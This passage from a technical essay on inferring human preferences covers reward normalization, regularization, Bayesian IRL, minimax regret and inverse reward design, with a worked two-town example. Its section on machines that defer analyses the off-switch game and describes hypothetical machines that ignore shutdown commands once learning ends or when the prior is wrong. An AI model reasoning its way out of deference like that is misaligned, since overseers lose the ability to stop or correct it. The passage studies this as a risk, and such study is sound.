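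So the restriction can make the solution unique, but it can also leave the equations with no exact solution. In that case, Cao and colleagues suggest solving them by least squares, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible by that measure. If the traveller stayed in B only 70% of the time, the least-squares solution would be a difference of 2.23, halfway between the conflicting answers from A and B.

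The restriction can also make the answer less stable. Suppose setting off from A leads to B only one percentage point more often than staying does. To find $v(B) - v(A)$, the observer must divide the logarithm of her odds by $0.5 \times 0.01$, so an error of 0.1 in that logarithm becomes an error of 20 in $v(B) - v(A)$.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, relies on the same restriction. It trains a classifier to tell the person's moves from those of a program that imitates her. The classifier's score has the form

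$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ is meant to capture the reward and $h$ the value of being in each state. When the imitation is perfect, the classifier can do no better than guess, and the score equals $\log \pi(a|s)$. As Kang points out, an observer could get that quantity simply by counting choices. The method recovers the reward only if the split between $g$ and $h$ is unique, and Kang lists four requirements for this: a state-only reward, actions with certain outcomes, suitably connected states that the data cover, and training that reaches the exact optimum.

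### A constant value function

The simplest choice is to make $v$ the same everywhere. The reward is then $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$ plus a constant, which restates her behaviour as a preference. In the two-town example, this implies she doesn't mind which town she is in when the border closes.

A constant $v$ means that no state offers better prospects than any other, so looking ahead would never change her choice. Cao and colleagues find this assumption in a common version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where the probability of a sequence of events is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward. This amounts to choosing each action by its immediate reward alone, rather than planning ahead. They conclude that many methods tacitly treat the person as short-sighted.

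If she does in fact plan ahead, the observer's estimate mixes what she enjoys with what she expects. Cao and colleagues show that, in a task with a deadline and no discounting, fitting such a model with rewards that may change over time returns, up to a constant for each step,

$$R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

A student may dislike revising but revise every evening before an exam. The estimate assigns revising a high reward because revising improves her prospects. The estimate matches her behaviour but also implies that she would keep revising if the university cancelled the exam.

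### A reference action worth zero

Econometricians usually choose one action in each state and set its reward to zero. Call this reference action $a_s$. Kang presents the proof, due to Magnac and Thesmar, that this identifies all the other rewards. With $\lambda = 1$, it has three steps:

1. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives the difference between the values of the two actions.
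2. Because the reference action has no reward of its own, the value function satisfies $v(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a_s] - \log \pi(a_s|s)$. This equation has exactly one bounded solution, which the observer can calculate without knowing any rewards.
3. With $v$ known, the formula for the family gives every remaining reward.

In the equation in the second step, $-\log \pi(a_s|s)$ is large if she seldom takes the reference action, so the observer concludes that the state must offer something much better.

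In the two towns, suppose staying is the reference action. She stays in A only 20% of the time, so $v(A) = -2\log 0.2 = 3.22$. She stays in B 80% of the time, so $v(B) = -2\log 0.8 = 0.45$. Being locked in A is then better by 5.55, the exact reverse of the state-only answer. If setting off is the reference action instead, the equations are

$$v(A) - \tfrac12 v(B) = -\log 0.8, \qquad v(B) - \tfrac12 v(A) = -\log 0.2.$$

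Subtracting the first from the second gives $\tfrac32(v(B) - v(A)) = \log 4$. The difference is 0.92, and B is better by 1.85.

Kang calls the reference action a normalization and not a restriction, because the model can still reproduce any behaviour. That is true of her behaviour while the border is open. But setting the reference action's reward to zero in every state assumes that the action is worth the same everywhere. The number zero itself doesn't matter, because if the action were worth −7 in every state, setting it to zero would only add a constant to all the rewards. Choosing "stay" as the reference therefore assumes that a month of staying in A is exactly as pleasant as a month of staying in B, which is what an adviser would want to find out.

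Sometimes the observer has evidence about the reference action. In Kang's example, a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, the reference action is replacement, and its payoff is the cost of a new engine. Van der Laan and colleagues allow for such evidence with a more general rule, which fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy at a known amount $g(s)$. Records of actual rewards could supply $g(s)$, and without them researchers may set it to zero for convenience. If $g$ is zero and the reference policy gives every action equal weight, the rewards in each state must sum to zero. For the two towns, this makes $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ equal, so being locked in either is equally good.

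### The smallest sum of squares

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward function in the family with the smallest average square:

$$\min_v \;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a]\right)^2\right],$$

where the outer average weights each state and action by how often they occur in the long run. For the two towns, it is easier to weight all four rewards equally. Setting the derivatives with respect to $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ to zero gives

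$$1.5\,v(A) - v(B) = -\log 0.8, \qquad 1.5\,v(B) - v(A) = -\log 0.2.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $2.5\,(v(B) - v(A)) = \log 4$, so the difference is 0.55 and being locked in B is better by 1.11. Weighting by frequency only adds a constant to the rewards in this case.

This rule guarantees that a solution exists and is unique, and it also gives some stability. It takes the reward $\lambda \log \pi$ and removes the part that shaping could have produced. This step is an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector, so it can't magnify the weighted average error in $\log \pi$. The estimate may still be far off in a state that she rarely visits.

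Belomestny and colleagues also calculate how quickly the error shrinks as the number $N$ of recorded choices grows. If $d$ numbers describe a state and $\beta$ measures how smoothly values vary between states, the squared error falls roughly as

$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta + d)}.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and two numbers per state, ten times as much data cuts the squared error by a factor of about 4.6. With twelve numbers per state, the factor is only 1.8. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case, even if it knows the shaping term.

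But the estimate converges to the least-squares reward, which is not necessarily the person's own. Belomestny and colleagues state that their rule selects a representative of the family and does not remove the ambiguity. The rule implies that the traveller's feelings are as mild as her behaviour allows. It also spreads them out, so she likes living in B, slightly enjoys the journey there and slightly dislikes the journey back.

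The table lists the rewards that each rule gives. The state-only rule leaves a constant open, so its row sets the average to zero.

| Rule | Stay in A | Set off from A | Stay in B | Set off from B | Advantage of being locked in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant value (zero) | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares | −0.83 | 0.28 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 1.11 |
| Setting off worth zero | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.85 |
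| State only | −1.39 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 5.55 |
| Staying worth zero | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | −5.55 |

All five rows predict the same behaviour while the border is open. Suppose she is in A shortly before it closes, and moving to B would carry a penalty equivalent to 3 units of reward. An adviser using the state-only rule would recommend the move, but one using the smallest sum of squares would not. An adviser who set the reward for staying to zero would tell her to remain in A even if there were no penalty.

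### Wants that change over time

People's wants may also change while they are being observed. If the reward function can differ at every step, each step adds another set of free parameters. Shehab and colleagues study two rules for this case, in tasks with a fixed deadline.

Their first rule chooses rewards that change as few times as possible. The algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each period for as long as one unchanging reward function can explain the behaviour, then starting another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in a reasonable amount of time.

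For example, suppose the traveller spends two months in the two towns, and in the last month, when the future no longer matters, she sets off half the time from either town. If her rewards never change, her behaviour in the first month can differ only because of where she would then spend the last month. This must shift her log odds of setting off by equal and opposite amounts in A and B. If she sets off from A 80% of the time and from B 20% of the time in the first month, the shifts are 1.39 and −1.39, so one reward function can explain both months. If she instead sets off from B 30% of the time, the second shift is −0.85, and the algorithm returns rewards that differ between the two months.

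The rule assumes that preferences rarely change. When several dates for a change would fit, the algorithm always reports the earliest. An error in the observed frequencies of behaviour could look like a change of mind, so Shehab and colleagues also develop versions that allow for such errors. Even with the smallest number of changes, many reward functions may fit. In a period only one month long, the value function is as unconstrained as before, and the algorithm picks any reward function that fits.

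Shehab and colleagues' second rule assumes that all the rewards reflect a few fixed concerns, such as speed and safety, whose weights change over time. The observer need not name these concerns in advance. If the rewards form a table with one column for each moment, the number of concerns is the table's rank, and the rule selects the lowest rank that fits the observed behaviour. Minimizing rank exactly is hard, so they replace it with a convex penalty that computers can minimize more easily.

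### Which predictions depend on the rule

Economists call predictions about changed circumstances counterfactuals. In *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021), Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues show that some counterfactuals can be uniquely determined even when the rewards cannot, while others depend on the normalization. They illustrate both kinds with firms entering and leaving a market and with farmers' land use.

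For example, suppose a firm pays 100 to enter a market and gets 60 for its equipment when it leaves, with a discount factor of 0.9. An economist who can't observe the resale value sets it to zero. The model still fits the firm's behaviour because shaping adjusts the other rewards to compensate. The estimated cost of entry falls to $100 - 0.9 \times 60 = 46$, and the estimated profit for each period the firm stays falls by 6.

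If the government pays a fixed subsidy of 20 to each firm that enters, the economist adds 20 to the reward for entering and predicts the firm's response correctly. If it instead pays 20% of the cost of entry, the true subsidy is again 20, but the economist calculates 9.2 and predicts too small a response. Adding a known amount to the rewards is safe because the candidates still differ by the same shaping term. Multiplying some of the rewards also multiplies part of the shaping term, so the term no longer cancels.

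The same happens in the two towns. If someone pays the traveller 1 each time she sets off from B, every row of the table predicts that she will leave B 37% of the time instead of 20%. But the predictions differ if a new railway halves whatever she likes or dislikes about setting off. With a constant value of zero, she would leave B 34% of the time. With setting off worth zero, there is nothing to halve, so she would still leave B 20% of the time. With staying worth zero, she would enjoy the journey from A, which she loves, half as much, and would leave A 67% of the time instead of 80%. Even adding a constant to all the rewards, which is otherwise harmless, would change these predictions.

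An economist or adviser can check for this problem in advance by computing the prediction under several normalizations. If the predictions differ, they depend partly on the normalization.

### How strongly to regularize

Penalties like Tikhonov's also need a strength, $\alpha$. The best-known way to set it, the discrepancy principle, is to choose the largest $\alpha$ for which the misfit is no greater than the known error in the data. Fitting the data more closely would mean fitting the errors.

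Applied to the unstable equations $x + y = 2$ and $x + 1.001y = 2.002$, the principle gives these answers:

| Assumed size of the error | Answer $(x, y)$ |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 2) |
| 0.0001 | (0.14, 1.86) |
| 0.0005 | (0.71, 1.29) |
| 0.001 | (1.00, 1.00) |

Every row uses the same data. Only the observer's belief about the data's accuracy changes, and that belief determines whether $x$ is worth nothing or as much as $y$.

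In 1984 the Soviet mathematician A. B. Bakushinskii proved that no method that chooses $\alpha$ from the data alone can be guaranteed to work for an ill-posed problem. Suppose a method uses only the data, and its answers always approach the truth as the errors shrink to zero. Perfect data are possible at every error level, so the method must solve them exactly. Now take a series of perfect data sets, each from a different unknown, that come closer and closer to some data $f$. Each is also a slightly wrong record of $f$, so the method's answers must approach the solution for $f$. Since those answers are the exact solutions, the exact solution varies continuously with the data, and so the problem was not unstable to begin with.

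The theorem concerns the worst case, and methods that ignore the error level often work well in practice. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to problems with finitely many unknowns and a single solution, such as the pair of equations, where the inverse is continuous. The table shows the difficulty that remains in such problems.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing $\alpha$ for their own penalty from the data alone, by setting it just below the value at which all the rewards become zero. For the two towns that value is 2, but every smaller $\alpha$ gives the same answer.

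In cross-validation, another common method, the observer fits the reward function to part of the record and chooses the $\alpha$ that best predicts the rest. This deals well with errors that come from seeing only a limited number of choices, but it can't correct for the person's own mistakes, because she makes them in both parts of the record. If a driver keeps missing her turning, a reward function that gives her a reason to miss it predicts her next trips better than one that doesn't.

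In value learning, then, the error level has two parts. The observer can calculate the sampling error from the number of recorded choices. The rest is how far her choices stray from her wants, and here the observer has to make an assumption. In the entropy-regularized model, the assumption is $\lambda$. Belomestny and colleagues, for example, take $\lambda$ as known and, for their results on smooth problems, assume that the values of the best and worst actions never differ by more than some amount $\Gamma$. With $k$ actions, this implies that she takes even the worst one with probability at least

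$$\frac{1}{1 + (k-1)\,e^{\Gamma/\lambda}}.$$

Using the same $\lambda$ everywhere is also an assumption. Suppose a shopper picks one brand of coffee over another 90% of the time in a quiet shop and 60% of the time in a crowded one. An observer who uses a single $\lambda$ concludes that her preference is less than a fifth as strong in the crowded shop. But if distraction makes $\lambda$ about 5.4 times higher there, her preference is the same in both shops.

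Applied to people, the discrepancy principle means choosing the simplest reward function that leaves no more choices unexplained than the person's assumed error rate allows. If the driver misses her turning on 15 trips out of 100, an observer who assumes that she errs on up to 20% of trips can conclude that she only wants to get home. An observer who assumes 5% has to find a reason for at least ten of the missed turnings, such as a liking for the longer road. Recording more trips would give a more precise estimate of how often she misses the turning, but it would not show how many of the misses were mistakes.

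## Priors over reward functions, and acting without picking one

Penalties and normalizations select a single reward function even when many fit the behaviour equally well. An observer can instead keep all the candidates, either by giving each a probability or by using the whole feasible reward set to decide. An adviser to the traveller with two towns could then tell her that B is probably better, or that either town could be better.

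### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior over reward functions and update it on what the person does. They assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, so a record $D$ of states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$ gives

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each reward function after the observer has seen the record. The observer does not need to know her complete policy or assume that she never makes mistakes.

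No simple formula describes the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their program starts at a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change to one reward. It accepts a change that raises the posterior, and accepts any other with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. After many steps, the reward functions it visited form a sample from the posterior. Hong and colleagues note that practitioners usually prefer a single estimate because it is easier to compute in large environments.

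As in Tikhonov's formula, a Gaussian prior acts as a squared penalty. With an independent prior of variance $\sigma^2$ on each reward,

$$-\log P(R \mid D) = -\sum_i \log \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_s R(s)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The first sum is the misfit and the second is the penalty. A Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, gives the absolute-value penalty in the same way. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's margin rule, applied to a fully known optimal policy, returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior.

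A prior can also encode an assumption its author didn't intend. For planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir want most states to have low rewards and a few, the goals, to have high ones. The Beta distribution they propose peaks at both ends of the scale, but it is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones.

They prove that an observer acting on a posterior should follow the policy that is optimal for the average reward function. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its expected value is its value under the average rewards. This makes planning easier, but the spread of the posterior then has no influence on the choice. A drink that is certainly worth 1 and a drink equally likely to be worth 11 or −9 count as equally good.

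### Odds that no data can move

Suppose that every possible record of behaviour is equally probable under two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. Dividing Bayes' theorem for one by Bayes' theorem for the other gives

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \cdot \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

Ten million choices therefore leave the odds between $R_1$ and $R_2$ exactly where the prior put them.

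For example, suppose every quiet flat in a city is also central, and every noisy one is far out. A tenant pays 10 more for a quiet, central flat. If $x$ is what quiet is worth to her and $y$ is what the location is worth, an observer can infer only that $x + y = 10$ from her behaviour. Suppose the observer has independent normal priors centred on zero, with variance 1 for $x$ and 4 for $y$. The most probable pair minimizes $x^2 + y^2/4$ along the line. This divides the 10 in proportion to the variances, giving (2, 8). A second observer with the variances swapped gets (8, 2).

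Both observers are also confident. Once the sum is known exactly, the posterior variance of $x$ is $1 \times 4/(1+4) = 0.8$. The first observer is 95% sure that quiet is worth between 0.25 and 3.75, and the second that it is worth between 6.25 and 9.75. The tenant's behaviour can't show whose prior was better, because both priors give the sum a variance of 5, so both observers predicted it equally well.

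This overconfidence is general. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) compares two ways of reporting uncertainty when the data determine only a set of possible values. With large samples, the set of most probable values under a Bayesian posterior leaves out part of the estimated set, while a conventional confidence set covers all of it and extends slightly beyond.

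Behaviour can change an observer's mind about a question it doesn't settle. If an observer gives the traveller's four rewards independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, then before seeing her behaviour, the observer considers it equally likely that being locked in A or in B is better. After the observer learns her policy exactly, the advantage of B has a Gaussian distribution with mean 1.11, the figure that the smallest sum of squares gave, and standard deviation $1.79\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, the probability that B is better is 73%. Her behaviour ruled out the reward functions that didn't fit, and the prior favours B among those that remain. The probability therefore depends partly on the observer's choice of $\tau$, and would be 89% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 62% at $\tau = 2$.

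On other questions, evidence doesn't change the observer's beliefs at all. If an observer's prior treats a farmer's love of sunshine as independent of everything else about her, no record of her farming will change what the observer believes about it. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) concludes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because using Bayesian methods on a problem without a unique solution leaves some beliefs unchanged by the data.

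Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can sometimes make a quantity identifiable in the Bayesian sense when the data alone don't identify it. In an extreme case, an observer is sure that a tenant values location exactly four times as much as quiet. The observer can then work out both values from the 10, but only because the prior supplied the ratio.

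### Why a uniform prior isn't neutral

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who is "completely agnostic". But a prior is uniform only under a particular description of the person's wants, and it becomes uneven under a different one.

Suppose an observer knows only that an hour of a commuter's time is worth between $1 and $100 to her. A uniform prior over that range gives a 9% probability that it is worth less than $10. A second observer describes the same preference as the time the commuter would give up to save $1, which lies between 0.01 and 1 hours. A uniform prior over those times gives a 91% probability that an hour is worth less than $10. The two observers will come to agree if the commuter often chooses between a fast train and a cheap bus, but not if she never has to trade money against time.

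Removing the limits on a uniform prior causes a different problem. Adding the same number, however large, to every reward changes none of the person's choices, so the range of equally probable reward functions is infinite and their probabilities can't add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir mention a prior without limits as an option, but Poirier warns that such priors can lead to posteriors that aren't probability distributions.

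### Brittle and stable posteriors

Sprungk (2019) explains in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* that, under mild conditions, the posterior exists, is unique and varies continuously with the data, so it meets all three of Hadamard's conditions. However, this uniqueness applies to the distribution, not the reward function. The observer must also choose a prior and a behavioural model, and small errors in either might matter.

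Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that two analysts with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, however much of it they have.

In their simplest example, the task is to estimate the average of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, given one observation at 0.5. In the original model, a parameter $\theta$ with a uniform prior moves the distribution from the low end to the high end, and the posterior estimate of the average is 0.5. The altered model is the same, except that for every $\theta$ below 0.999 it makes observations in a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less likely. The interval is so narrow that the two models make almost the same predictions. But once the observation falls in the interval, the posterior puts almost all its weight on $\theta$ above 0.999, and the estimate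 rises to nearly 1. Hong and colleagues' example of a person who wildly overestimates a narrow band of numbers works the same way.

Owhadi and colleagues argue against dismissing the altered model for making the data so improbable. An observer can learn only if some candidates make the data more probable than others do, they say, and the same differences cause the instability. In another example, the observer wants the probability that an outcome exceeds 0.75 and fixes only the expected average of the outcomes, at 0.375. Before any data, the highest estimate from any allowed prior is 0.5. If every candidate distribution has to make the data equally probable, the highest estimate stays at 0.5, but the observer learns nothing. If the candidates may make the data between half and twice as probable as a reference distribution does, the highest estimate rises to 0.8. With a factor of 10 instead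 of 2, it rises to 0.99.

These results apply only to data that come from a continuous range and are recorded finely enough. Owhadi and colleagues say that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. This kind of brittleness therefore doesn't affect a record of which drink someone chose, but it may affect a precise record of steering angles.

Sprungk proves that posteriors are stable. If two priors differ by at most $d$ in the probability they give to any event, the posteriors differ by at most

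$$\frac{2d}{Z}.$$

Here the evidence, $Z$, is the record's average probability under the candidates, relative to its probability under the best-fitting one. He proves similar bounds for errors in the behavioural model.

The two sets of theorems don't conflict, because they use different measures of closeness between models. Owhadi and colleagues compare what the models predict over all the data that might have occurred, so a difference within a narrow interval adds little to the distance. Sprungk compares the logarithms of the probabilities the models give to the data that did occur, averaged over the parameters. By that measure, the two models in the example are about 20.7 apart, the natural logarithm of a billion, and his theorem doesn't guarantee similar posteriors at that distance. To rely on the guarantee, an observer therefore has to know that the behavioural model is accurate for the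 specific choices in the record.

The guarantee also weakens as the record grows, because most reward functions fit a long record far worse than the best ones do, which makes $Z$ small. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds, which show that sensitivity to the prior not only can but in general will grow as $Z$ shrinks.

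For questions that behaviour doesn't settle, the effect is severe. Suppose an observer's posterior gives a 50% probability that B is the better town to be locked in, but the observer admits that the prior might be slightly wrong. The right prior could be a mixture of 99% of the chosen one and 1% of any other. Some reward functions that favour A fit the behaviour as well as any can, and so do some that favour B. In that case, an exact formula that Sprungk quotes from the literature on robust statistics gives the highest possible posterior probability as

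$$\frac{0.99\,Z \times 0.5 + 0.01}{0.99\,Z + 0.01}.$$

If $Z$ is 0.01, the probability could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. If a longer record reduces $Z$ to 0.001, the range widens to about 5% to 95%. When behaviour does settle a question, such observers eventually converge as data accumulate, because no reward function that supports one of the answers still fits the behaviour.

### Keeping the whole feasible set

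An observer who doesn't trust any prior can report the feasible set. Estimating it is a well-defined statistical problem because the set, unlike the reward function, is unique. The observer estimates the policy and the transitions, then computes the set from those estimates.

Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues worked out what this costs for a person who always takes the best action, in tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$. They assume that the observer can test any action in any state to see where it leads. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, they proved in 2023 that estimating the set to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, takes a number of tests of the order of

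$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

and that testing every action equally often is enough, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many tests, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many. The $S$ in the brackets is the price of keeping every candidate. The set contains a reward function for each possible value function, so the observer has to know where actions lead well enough for all of them at once.

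An observer with only a fixed record can't run such tests. Belomestny and colleagues note that one analysis of this case assumes the data cover enough situations. Filippo Lazzati and colleagues, who don't control the coverage, bracket the feasible set between a smaller set and a larger one. In either setting, more data locate the edges of the set more precisely but don't bring them closer together.

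One compromise is to use many priors. The economists Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa keep a single prior for whatever the data can revise, allow every possible prior for the rest, and report the range of posterior answers. In the tenant's case, the single prior describes the sum, and its influence fades as data arrive. If neither quiet nor a central location can have negative worth, the reported range for quiet is 0 to 10.

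That range may be too wide to be useful. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, a 2019 working paper, therefore considers only priors within some distance of a benchmark and chooses the estimate whose worst expected loss over those priors is smallest. At a distance of zero, this is ordinary Bayesian inference. A larger distance protects against more mistakes in the benchmark but gives a less definite answer, and the data can't determine what the distance should be.

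### Choosing by regret

Sooner or later an adviser with a set of reward functions has to recommend something. Minimax regret is a popular rule, which Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied to decision processes with incompletely known rewards in 2009. The regret of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$ is how much worse it is than the best policy for $R$, and the rule selects

$$\min_\pi \max_{R} \left[\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)\right],$$

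where $R$ ranges over the set and $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ under $R$.

Suppose again that the traveller is in A shortly before the border closes, and that moving to B carries a penalty of 3. Her behaviour puts no limit on how much better or worse B might be, so the largest possible regret is infinite whatever she does. To use the rule, the adviser has to bound the set of reward functions.

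One adviser assumes that all four of her rewards are between −3 and 3. The advantage of being locked in B then ranges from −6.15 to 9.85 across the reward functions that fit. Her regret could be as high as 6.15 + 3 = 9.15 if she moves, but at most 9.85 − 3 = 6.85 if she stays, so this adviser tells her to stay.

Another adviser assumes a limit on how much she cares about travelling itself, so that in each town the rewards for staying and setting off differ by at most 2. The advantage of B then lies between −2.45 and 13.55. Her regret could be as high as 5.45 if she moves and 10.55 if she stays, so this adviser tells her to move.

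With two options, minimax regret gives the same choice as assuming the truth lies at the midpoint of the range. The midpoint is 1.85 when the limits are on the rewards and 5.55 when they are on the feelings about travel, and widening either set of limits does not change its midpoint. The outcome therefore depends on the shape of the boundary, which the adviser chose. The table shows the most each adviser would have her pay to be in B.

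| Assumption about her rewards | Rule for acting | Most she should pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian prior, equal variances | Highest expected value | 1.11 |
| No reward beyond 3 or −3 | Smallest worst regret | 1.85 |
| Staying and setting off differ by at most 2 | Smallest worst regret | 5.55 |
| No reward beyond 3 or −3 | Move only if every candidate agrees | Nothing |

The last row applies a different rule, unanimity, to the same set as the second row. This rule protects her from a move she would dislike, but it also keeps her in A whenever there is any doubt. Whether she would want that protection depends on her attitude to risk, which the four rewards don't describe.

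### Treating instructions as evidence

Reward functions that people write for machines are incomplete too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and the robot drives into it.

They propose that the robot treat the written reward function as evidence about the intended one. The engineer is more likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it produces, in the environment she had in mind, scores well by her true wants. If $w$ lists her true weights on features such as grass and dirt, and $\tilde\phi$ counts how much of each feature the robot would meet there when following the written reward $\tilde w$, then

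$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right),$$

where $\beta$ is how good she is at writing rewards. There was no lava in that environment, so the formula doesn't contain her weight on it. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays at the prior, however carefully she wrote the rest. Here the persistence of the prior is useful, because it tells the robot which parts of its instructions are empty.

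Uncertainty alone wouldn't keep the robot out of the lava. If the prior on that weight is symmetric around zero, its average is zero, and a robot that maximizes expected reward drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add risk-averse planning, which counts possible bad outcomes more heavily. In their simulations, lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. The cautious robot entered it far less often than one that took its instructions literally, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements. All the methods did much worse when a program first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had only these labels to reason from, which made it harder to find a reward function that matched the engineer's instructions and to judge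 how uncertain to be about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. They add that the method can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some probability to a reward function close to the true one.

### Asking the person

A machine can also ask the person to make a choice she hasn't faced before. If the question is well chosen, her answer can distinguish between reward functions that her past behaviour couldn't.

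Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee or a kitchen utensil past obstacles. A person's demonstrations usually show clearly how much she cares about some features, such as the distance to a laptop, but not others, such as the distance to a bystander. The robot therefore builds a prior over feature weights that is narrow for the well-demonstrated features, flat for the neglected ones and concentrated near zero for those that seem irrelevant. It then shows her pairs of movements and asks which she prefers, choosing the pairs whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most.

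In simulations, this prior scored 13.0% higher on average after five questions than the standard method, which starts from everything the demonstrations appear to show. In a study with 12 people, the prior improved the learned rewards, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. But one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and in the simulations, when answers considered only that feature, the robot learned nothing about how to balance it against the rest.

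A language model helps decide which features are irrelevant, and the robot has little reason to ask about a feature whose weight it already takes to be zero. If a feature is wrongly judged irrelevant, the robot's questions will tend to miss the mistake. The study with participants didn't test this, because the robot was given the correct sorting of features in advance.

### Machines that defer

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) introduced what are now called assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one reward function but only the person knows it. The machine gains by watching her, asking questions and letting her correct it, because her actions are evidence about the reward it is supposed to maximize.

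The same four researchers analysed the simplest case in 2017 as the off-switch game. Suppose a machine is about to book a trip that is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Booking without asking has an expected value of 2, and cancelling has a value of 0. If the machine lets the owner decide, and she always decides correctly, the expected value is 6. Deferring is therefore the best way for the machine to pursue its goal, so it doesn't need an outside rule to make it defer.

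This incentive depends on how the machine's confidence compares with the person's reliability. If the trip is good with probability $p$ and she decides wrongly with probability $e$, deferring is worth $10p - 10e$ and booking without asking is worth $20p - 10$. When booking looks better than cancelling, deferring is therefore best only if $e < 1 - p$, that is, if she errs less often than the machine would. At $p = 0.6$, the machine defers to anyone who is right more than 60% of the time, but at $p = 0.99$ it books without consulting someone who is right 97% of the time.

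Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called the resulting objection the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that keeps learning will eventually learn all that its prior allows. After that, a command to stop gives it no new information, so it has no reason to obey. Uncertainty that no observation can reduce doesn't give it a reason either. If two reward functions predict the same commands, a command can't show which one is right, so the machine does best to act on their average.

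The danger is greatest if the person's true reward function lies outside the prior. The machine then settles on the candidate that best predicts her behaviour and treats her protests as mistakes. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey gives examples in which an error in the programmed set of reward functions removes the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

Once the machine stops deferring to the person, her safety depends on the prior having included her true reward function and on the model of her being right. A defender can argue that the end of deference is not a problem if both assumptions hold, because a machine that has finished learning then does what she wants and overrules her only when she slips, as a good navigator would correct a driver about to miss her turning. But the ability to switch the machine off was supposed to protect her if those assumptions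 were false.

A broader prior is less likely to exclude the true reward function. Giving every possibility some probability is known as Cromwell's rule. Owhadi and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, following this rule lets the posterior converge to the truth when the model is right, but with continuous data and a slightly wrong model, it makes the posterior as brittle as possible. A broad prior over rewards also doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how the person chooses.

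The machine could also assume that her wants change, so that it never finishes learning them and always has a reason to listen to her. How much it listens then depends on how fast it assumes they change. A more direct remedy is to require the machine to obey a stop command whatever it believes about her wants. But deference then no longer comes from uncertainty, which was the original attraction of assistance games.

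All of these replies except the last also need a value for $e$. A machine that sees its owner cancel a trip has to decide whether she disliked the trip or made a mistake, and the cancellation is consistent with both.

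## When the person's rationality is also unknown

Every observer so far has assumed something about how the person chooses, for example that she always takes the best action or that her errors follow the Boltzmann formula. An observer who trusts none of these models could try to infer both what she wants and how she chooses from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, because her behaviour is then consistent with any set of wants.

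### Any reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann call the unknown rule a planner. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of the person's skills, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$
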